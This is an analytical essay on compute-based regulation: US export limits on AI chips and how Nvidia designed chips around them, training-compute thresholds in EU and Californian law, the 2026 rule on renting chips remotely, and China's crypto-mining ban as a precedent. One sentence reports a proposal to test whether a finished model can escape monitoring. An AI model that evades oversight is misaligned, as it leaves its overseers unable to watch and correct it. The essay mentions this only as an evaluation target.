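The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so without this adjustment the same chip would score about twice as high at 8 bits. For a chip that handles several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

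### The A800, H800 and H20

Under the October 2022 limits, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS had evidently set the limits with that chip in mind. BIS included link speed because the chips in a large training run have to keep passing results to one another.

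Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic speed the same and slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100 and, according to the research group Epoch AI, had the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
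| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on 2,048 H800s. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that were as fast at arithmetic as the one the United States had just banned.

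In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever their links. The new rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to escape the limit by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. If a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres were divided in half, each half would have a TPP of only 3,000, but its density would still be 7.5, so the rule would cover it. Four quarters with a TPP of 1,500 each would escape, although a buyer would have many more chips to connect.

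The rule also had a lower band. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, and a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed one if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It used silicon the same size as the H100's, with about 85% of the arithmetic speed removed.

A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, so the second set of limits achieved much more than the first. But TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory, and the H20's was higher than the H100's, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,300. Bandwidth matters most for running a model after training, so the H20 was rather good for some kinds of use even though it was weak for training. To produce each token, the chip has to read the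 parts of the model that it is using. If those parts take up 40 GB, an H20 can read them 100 times a second and an H100 about 82 times, which limits how fast each can answer a single user.

Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them models that Nvidia had weakened to fit under the limits. If all of them had been H20s, their combined arithmetic speed would have equalled that of about 150,000 H100s. The limits greatly reduced the computing power China could buy, but did not come close to cutting off its supply.

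### The B30A and the thresholds of January 2026

A limit on each chip has the same weakness as the old limit on each supercomputer, because AI developers always link their chips into clusters. Nvidia's proposed B30A would have had half the performance of the company's best chip, the B300, at about half the price, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by IFP, a think tank that favours tight controls. A buyer could have made up for the lower performance by ordering twice as many chips. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equivalent cluster of B300s.

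The B30A's TPP would have been about 30,000. In January 2026, BIS set new thresholds that excluded it, applying case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These figures correspond roughly to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The MI325X can do about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,912, less than half a percent below the threshold.

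This time BIS had fitted the threshold to existing products, and it took steps to stop manufacturers from designing new ones to fit it. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, so a special version for China does not qualify. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before each shipment to confirm their specifications. The threshold now includes memory bandwidth, which closes the gap that made the H20 attractive. These measures are improvements, but they do not address clusters. To do that, a regulator has to limit quantities or count the total processing performance of a data centre, as US rules on rented computing power now do.

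### Training compute in European and Californian law

Laws on AI developers instead use thresholds to decide who has safety duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

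Legislators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. For years, compute was also a fair guide to a model's abilities. It becomes less reliable as algorithms grow more efficient and developers can get the same result from fewer operations.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take

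10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

operations in two years, which is below the European line as well as the Californian one. It would drop below 10^25 after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, that would take about 25 months.

These figures may be too high or too low. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, so a saving measured at 10^26 operations may be smaller for a developer using far fewer. On the other hand, progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, has fallen about seven times faster since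 early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

Capable models can fall below California's threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so those models were not frontier models as California defines them. Few people expected this. In early 2025 Anthropic told the management scholar Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future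 models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26. Whether California's threshold is out of date therefore depends on its purpose. It may still identify the few largest models in the world. But a legislator worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as that ability takes less compute to achieve, because the harm doesn't depend on how the model ranks against newer ones.

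### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds can accept all this and still defend them as first filters that are easy to apply. They can argue that a threshold spares most products and developers from scrutiny, helps officials decide where to look more closely, and can be combined with better tests or updated when it becomes outdated. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some people in the supercomputer debate made a version of this argument, holding that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

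The supercomputer rules contained a filter of this kind. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling certain computers to countries such as China and Russia, even when the computer was too slow to need a licence. Westin reported that the government received 3,764 complete notices between February 1998 and September 2000. It let about 95% of the sales go ahead and asked for licence applications in the other 204 cases, of which 165 ended without approval. Commerce formally denied only 12 of those 165 and returned the rest, some because the paperwork was incomplete, so not all of them were dangerous. Still, the notices helped the government find the sales that deserved a second look with little effort. The government gave up this filter in January 2001, when it raised the thresholds for notices and licences to the same level.

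That filter was useful because it was set lower than the licence limit. When it was wrong, it usually flagged a harmless sale and briefly delayed the exporter. The threshold in SB 53 leads to a more serious error, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is, and so nothing prompts officials to examine it further. The European rule is better in this respect, because the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below 10^25 operations if it is as capable as those above.

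The promise to update thresholds deserves less confidence. The supercomputer limits failed even though American presidents revised them six times between 1993 and January 2001. Those revisions raised the limits, as computer makers wanted. A training-compute threshold, by contrast, usually needs to go down, which extends duties to developers who did not have them before. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

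Anthropic itself has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can't be sure of this, since large laboratories generally keep their training compute secret.

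Using other tests would help more than setting a new number, but developers may work around those too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, had improved them. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. This would resemble Nvidia's approach with the H800, which reduced the specification that BIS measured and kept the one that buyers wanted. Kaplan would instead test a finished model's abilities, test whether it can escape monitoring, and estimate how much AI contributes to building its successors.

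The filter argument is therefore right about low thresholds that lead to further tests, but it is a weak defence of a threshold used as the only test. Even a low threshold goes out of date. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations that covers today's abilities would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 within two years to keep covering them. A hundred H100s, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could do that much training in 81 days. Many universities could afford this, so the threshold would cover many developers whose models nobody is worried about.

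## Renting computing power that may not be bought

A limit on chip performance applies when someone ships or sells a chip, but an AI developer can use a chip remotely over a network. A company in Beijing can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on chips it could not lawfully import, and download the result. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, because no restricted chip had gone to a Chinese company.

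### Why renting a chip was not an export

The gap predated the chip controls by more than thirteen years. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly did not consider it an export when a foreigner used a program on an American server, provided they could not download it.

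The opinion became a loophole once the United States restricted AI chips. From October 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy restricted chips, even for a data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the Chinese company.

Chinese companies quickly noticed that they could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. By early 2026, the cloud had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the think tank IST.

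### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power rented this way. BIS gave no figure when it announced its new rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Its enforcement staff only began listing the countries where Chinese firms rent chips in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). Renting was not an export, so it produced no licence applications or customs records. The contracts are private, and some run through intermediaries.

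One clue is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked as delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Converting this into chips takes a lot of guesswork. If the figure is contract revenue and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, it would pay for about 720,000 H100s for one year, or 144,000 for five years. The figure also leaves out any rental that has continued.

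*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Those chips physically crossed the border, so the figure does not measure rentals.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of data-centre capacity inside China differ by a factor of 15, partly because the biggest tenant files no American-style annual report and several large landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. It is even harder for outsiders to tell how much of a foreign data centre a Chinese customer is renting.

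### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI throughout, following an executive order. A company that exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, can work out in five steps whether it needs a licence.

1. Identify the customers of the data centre where the chips will go. The rule applies if the data centre will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The data centre itself can be in any country.
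2. Add up the computing power those customers will get. The limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved.
3. Include linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole.
4. Consider what the exporter knows. A licence is necessary only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the intended use. Export regulations define this broadly, to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when somebody deliberately avoids finding out.
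5. Check the purpose. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show people.

A manufacturer cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the rule applies however small the share of American content. Officials decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it is too early to say whether the requirement amounts to a ban.

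Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way can finish by 21 December 2026.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies that are headquartered in the US or have an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

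### How large is 12,000,000 TPP?

Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

With Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of roughly 60,000, it is only about 200 chips.

A limit of 758 H100s is very small for frontier training. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 132 times the limit, and the largest clusters have grown since. Even the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 was about 2.7 times the limit. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 758 of them would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, and just over a year for one of 10^25.

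A developer that stays below the limit could still adapt an existing model, test new algorithms at small scale, or run a finished model for paying customers. The limit seems aimed at large training runs, and BIS has set it low enough for that purpose.

### Hard examples

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five companies. Each company supplies about 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, for a total of 55.4 million. The five sites would count as linked if a single operator ran them as one cloud. They probably would not if five unrelated companies ran them, although the definition includes digital links and a lawyer could argue that the customer's own software creates one. Each supplier might also know only about its own 700 chips.

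Splitting the work across sites slows training, because the chips take longer to exchange results. It barely slows the use of a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. So the rule should limit big training runs more effectively than the everyday use of models.

Ownership is harder to check. A start-up might have an office in Singapore, engineers in Shanghai and a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control. They can ask for a share register, but a nominee shareholder may conceal the real owner, and it is hard to determine where a company is headquartered when its managers work in three cities. A cautious supplier may refuse the customer, which would also hurt Singaporean companies that have a few Chinese investors and nothing to hide.

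A data centre's customers can also change after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Chile buys 5,000 H100s to serve a local bank, loses the bank six months later, and rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer. Under export law, a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country can count as a "transfer", even if the item doesn't move. The operator would therefore need a licence. The original exporter would not be liable if it had no reason to expect the change.

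The rule's text covers this example well, but the breach would be hard to detect. BIS makes few checks after shipment, and an inspector who visited Chile would find all 5,000 chips where they were supposed to be. To catch the operator, the inspector would need its customer records and some reason to doubt them.

The exemption for recommender systems has the same problem. A company that rents 5,000 H100s to rank videos could use them at night to train a language model, and the chips would look no different from outside.

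There is also a gap inside the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may still legally build data centres and use them from abroad. This is legal because a chip installed in Virginia, for example, has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House, is meant to bring some foreign use of American-hosted computing under export law. It still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

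### The case for the rule, and the objections

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies it as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

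A better argument is that cloud companies are easier to discipline than smugglers. They have fixed premises, bank loans and a constant need for new chips, so a threat to cut off their future supply is serious. Early reports support this. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. All this happened within about two weeks, well before the deadline for existing services.

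It also shows how widely the burden spreads. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in those countries that they could not ship servers the customers had already ordered, and many of those customers may have had no Chinese tenants at all. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to import chips, while a nearby American competitor can import the same chips as long as its supplier files reports. The Malaysian company has good reason to call that unfair. Malaysia's government also has to worry about penalties, since BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

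Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably object if BIS now treats what they did as a violation. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objected earlier that restricting remote access would probably also limit AI development in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

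The most serious objection for supporters is that the rule could weaken American control. If it pushes Chinese developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States loses the option of cutting off their access, because nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and run finished models overseas, AIAIAI.FYI reports. How much they lose by doing so depends on how many chips they can get at home.

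The best-known forecast of the effect concerns Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. That would be a real success for a policy meant to slow Chinese AI development, but the forecast assumes total loss of access, and Moonshot may keep some through licences, small contracts or evasion. A White House official has already accused it of obtaining banned chips illegally.

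### Is a four-year delay typical?

BIS issued its first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022 and closed most of the rental gap on 19 November 2026, just over four years later. It closed other gaps in the same controls much faster. The A800 and H800 lost their exemption after about a year, and the H20 needed a licence about eighteen months after BIS set the limits it was designed to fit.

Those repairs changed which chips needed a licence, but restricting rental meant changing what the law covered. Stanciuc reports doubts in August 2026 about whether BIS could police cloud computing, since its powers were designed for physical goods. Those doubts explain less of the delay than they seem to, because the controls of October 2022 already restricted some items according to their end use. The 2026 rule does much the same by regulating what happens to the chip after its sale. BIS issued it without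 waiting for the Senate, although a court could still find that the rule exceeded the agency's powers.

The government also had chances to act sooner. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required some buyers to promise not to pass on computing power outside 18 approved destinations, according to a summary on JD Supra. In January 2026, BIS required Chinese buyers of newly permitted chips to screen their remote users, according to the Federal Register, but did not address overseas rental. Commerce drafted rules on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, then shelved them.

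The changes in 2026 were mostly political. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models, and the enforcement review began within weeks. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, though he has since returned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

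So four years is unusually long for a change to a chip threshold. It may be normal for a gap that officials can close only by extending a rule to a new activity, at a cost to the companies that profit from that activity. The closest precedent is the supercomputer controls. Officials were still setting limits for single machines in 2002, two years after GAO warned about clusters. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that future compute rules should cover rental from the start.

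## Activity that moves abroad or goes underground: bans on crypto mining

When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines to other countries (displacement), while others kept mining in China in secret (concealment). Inspectors can deal with hidden machines at home, but a government can do little about machines abroad unless the other country helps. A Chinese AI developer can move its work abroad without shipping any hardware, by renting chips in Malaysia.

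Mining adds payments to the public record of a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin. Specialised computers guess numbers until one finds a number that lets its owner add the next batch of payments and collect new bitcoins. The software adjusts the difficulty so that this takes about ten minutes however many machines take part. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were making 160 quintillion guesses a second and drawing about 13 gigawatts of electricity. Miners measure computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a quintillion guesses.

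Bans on crypto mining are a close precedent for AI compute rules because mining, like AI, depends on buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of power. Mining is also unusually well measured for an illegal activity.

### China's ban of 2021

The ban began in the provinces. Inner Mongolia banned mining on environmental grounds in March 2021, and Sichuan and Xinjiang followed in May and June. Officials enforced it by cutting off electricity. *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) cites Chinese media reports that every crypto mine in Sichuan lost power at midnight on 20 June.

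In September the central government issued a national notice banning new mines, including any disguised as data centres, and ordered existing ones to wind down. It also barred power companies, especially small hydropower plants, from supplying mines, according to China Justice Observer. Local governments had a reason to comply, because Beijing would count the ban on new mines when it assessed how well they saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

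The table shows China's estimated share of world bitcoin mining. The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, and the later ones from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining-services company Luxor.

| Date | China's share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
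| July and August 2021 | about 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The April 2021 figure is in Mathis (2021), *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, and the latest figure is in Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. China's share was already falling fast before the ban, so the ban did not cause the whole decline.

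China's share of the world's mining has fallen, but the amount of mining there has increased because the world total has grown about sixfold. Chinese miners had about 70 EH/s in May 2021, when mining was legal (about 44% of a world total of 160 EH/s), and about 115 EH/s in June 2026, when it was illegal.

The ban looks more effective when measured by electricity use, which was one of Beijing's main concerns. China's share of the 13 gigawatts in May 2021 was about 5.7 gigawatts. Machines have since become much more efficient. In December 2025 the whole network was using about 190 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 20 megawatts per EH/s, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. If Chinese machines are about average, 115 EH/s takes 2.3 gigawatts, which is well under half the earlier figure but still a lot for a banned activity.

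### How disguised addresses distort the figures

Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' guesses and shares the rewards to steady their income. The pool can see each member's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and usually reveals its country. Several pools gave the Cambridge researchers totals for each country. These pools had only about 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, and the researchers assumed that the rest was divided among countries in the same proportions.

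Miners can hide their location by connecting through a server in another country, because the mining pool then records the server's location. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have more than 9% of world mining, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

The zero reported for that summer was partly misleading in the same way. In September China's reported mining jumped from zero to 30.5 EH/s, and in *Bitcoin mining* (2022) the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. Its figures imply that the world total rose by only about 16 EH/s, so the reported total outside China must have fallen by more than 14 EH/s. Most of that drop was probably Chinese mining that had been recorded in other countries.

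But most Chinese miners did switch off at first. De Vries and colleagues compared the pool data with the computing power of the whole network, which doesn't depend on miners' addresses. The pool data placed 44% of mining in China in May, and by early July the network had lost 45% of its power.

Routing through a distant server costs miners money, because a delay in announcing a correct guess can lose them the reward, so they do it mainly when they fear getting caught. The estimates are therefore least reliable just after a ban, when people most want to know whether it worked. Hashrate Index also uses data on machine sales and the software that runs the machines, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so its figures are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

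People can blame even a real drop in mining on the wrong cause. In December 2025 officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, and industry sources said 100 EH/s had gone offline, as Harper (2025) reported in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*. But a cold snap hit the United States at the same time, and two pools serving mainly North American miners lost about 200 EH/s as power supplies tightened. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that only about 20 EH/s of lasting losses might be due to the inspections.

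### Where the machines went

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that between April and August 2021 the US share of mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. These shares exaggerate the movement, since every other country's share rose when Chinese machines shut down. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August. It had already been growing quickly before the ban, so some of those machines would have gone to the United States anyway.

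By late December the network's computing power had almost returned to its level before the ban. Bitcoin's design helped the recovery by making mining more profitable outside China. The network issues about the same number of new coins whoever is mining, so once the difficulty adjusted to the loss of 45% of the computing power, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 82% more bitcoin (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82).

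Kazakhstan had trouble absorbing the newcomers. Mining there used an estimated 1.1 gigawatts or so in April 2021 and about 2.4 gigawatts by August. Repeated power cuts followed late in the year. The government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners. The Cambridge figures do not show how much of the shortage mining caused, but an extra gigawatt within months is a lot for a country of 19 million people. By June 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries, which Philpot attributes to years of electricity rationing and tighter rules.

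Russia's share also fell after an early gain, to below 5% by January 2022. It has since risen to 17.2%, second only to the United States at 36.7%.

The move probably made mining dirtier for a while. De Vries and colleagues estimated that the renewable share of mining's electricity fell from an average of 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, and that carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many now relied on Kazakhstan's inefficient coal plants. The estimate depends on the same flawed pool data. It may also understate the change, because it compares a full year with August, which falls in the wet season, when Chinese miners used to move to the hydropower provinces. Mining has become cleaner more recently, with electricity use rising by 38% in the 18 months to December 2025 but emissions by only 20%.

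China's own emissions from mining almost certainly fell, so moving mining abroad helped Beijing if it cared only about its national targets. But burning the same coal in another country does the same harm to the climate.

### Why mining came back to China

Mining returned mainly because some places had electricity that nobody else could use. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that mining there used surplus power that could not be sent elsewhere, and that new sites were under construction (Blockhead, *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*). An industry source said in the same Reuters report that local governments short of cash had also built too many data centres, which added to the glut (Channels TV, *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds*, 2025).

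A rough calculation shows why miners need cheap power. In mid-2026, mining machines making a combined one quadrillion guesses per second earned about $32 a day. At average efficiency they used about 480 kilowatt-hours a day, so they earned about 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A miner paying 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would lose money, while one paying 3 cents for surplus power would earn more than twice its power bill, before paying for the machines. This suggests that the recent fall in Chinese mining was partly due to the price of bitcoin, which had dropped by about half since October 2025. Philpot also credits enforcement in Xinjiang.

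Local officials may have good reasons to protect a mine that brings jobs and buys electricity. The most extreme known case predates the national notice. Between 2017 and 2021, Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, gave a mining company money and help with electricity, against existing rules. Shen (2023) reported in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison* that the company posed as a big-data business while using a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao told it to "put up a performance" for visiting inspectors. The court sentenced him to life in prison for this and for taking 125 million yuan in bribes.

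The company employed more than 1,000 people, so many of them must have known what it did. According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), senior officials learned of the scheme largely because of a business dispute. Genesis Mining, a customer, accused the company of keeping the proceeds and sued for the return of 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 mining machines, eventually with help from the German embassy.

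Enforcement since the ban has been weak in ways Beijing could have avoided. Officials seem to have tolerated remote mines in Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet, and the inspections of December 2025 may have started because some operators boasted on social media. China also never banned mining machines, so companies there can still legally make and sell them. The manufacturer Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, and some of those buyers probably used the machines to mine in China.

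### Venezuela and Iran

Venezuela bans all crypto mining, and the government reaffirmed the ban in May 2026 as electricity demand reached a nine-year high. Yet the country's estimated mining rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot's explanation is that the state does most of the mining, using power that the grid cannot deliver to consumers, while the police pursue private miners who draw on residential supplies. Estimates this small are uncertain, but if the explanation is right, the ban mostly reserves the industry for the government.

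In Iran, mining fell by 71% in the year to June 2026 because American and Israeli strikes had damaged the energy system. Iran had used heavily subsidised electricity to mine bitcoin and get round sanctions, so the government had little wish to stop it. In both countries, as in Xinjiang, mining depended more on who had spare electricity than on the law.

### A mining site and a frontier training site

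AI data centres compete with crypto miners for electricity and sometimes take over their sites. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. But mining machines can only mine, so converting a site means replacing the hardware. A frontier training site also differs from a small mine in almost every respect that affects how easily it can be moved or hidden.

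The table compares a hypothetical mine of 300 machines with a cluster of 100,000 H100s like xAI's. It assumes 3.25 kilowatts per mining machine, the average implied by the industry's claims about Xinjiang, and 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the power used by the server, networking and cooling.

| | Small mine | Frontier training site |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A barn or a few shipping containers | One or more very large buildings |
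| Power | About 1 megawatt | About 140 megawatts |
| Hardware supply | Several makers; legal to buy in China | Few makers; many sales need export licences |
| Networking | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between chips |
| Interruptions | Can switch off at any time | Stopping delays the whole training run |
| Staff | A few technicians | A large technical staff, with researchers who can work elsewhere |

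Networking is the difference between crypto mining and AI training that matters most for concealment. Each mining machine works independently, so an operator can divide 3,000 machines among ten valleys and lose almost no output. Dividing a training run this way would slow it down because it depends on fast links between chips.

AI data centres are harder to move abroad than crypto mines, mainly because of their power needs. Miners could follow cheap electricity because they were "unusually mobile" (ChinaTechNews, *The Last Cheap Watt*, 2026), whereas AI data centres have contracts with customers and need a more reliable supply. A miner can unplug a container of machines and restart them in another country within weeks, but anyone who wants 140 megawatts of dependable power may have to wait years for a grid connection.

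### American votes on data centres

Local restrictions on data centres in the United States will test how far AI construction moves. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that nearly all the results went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

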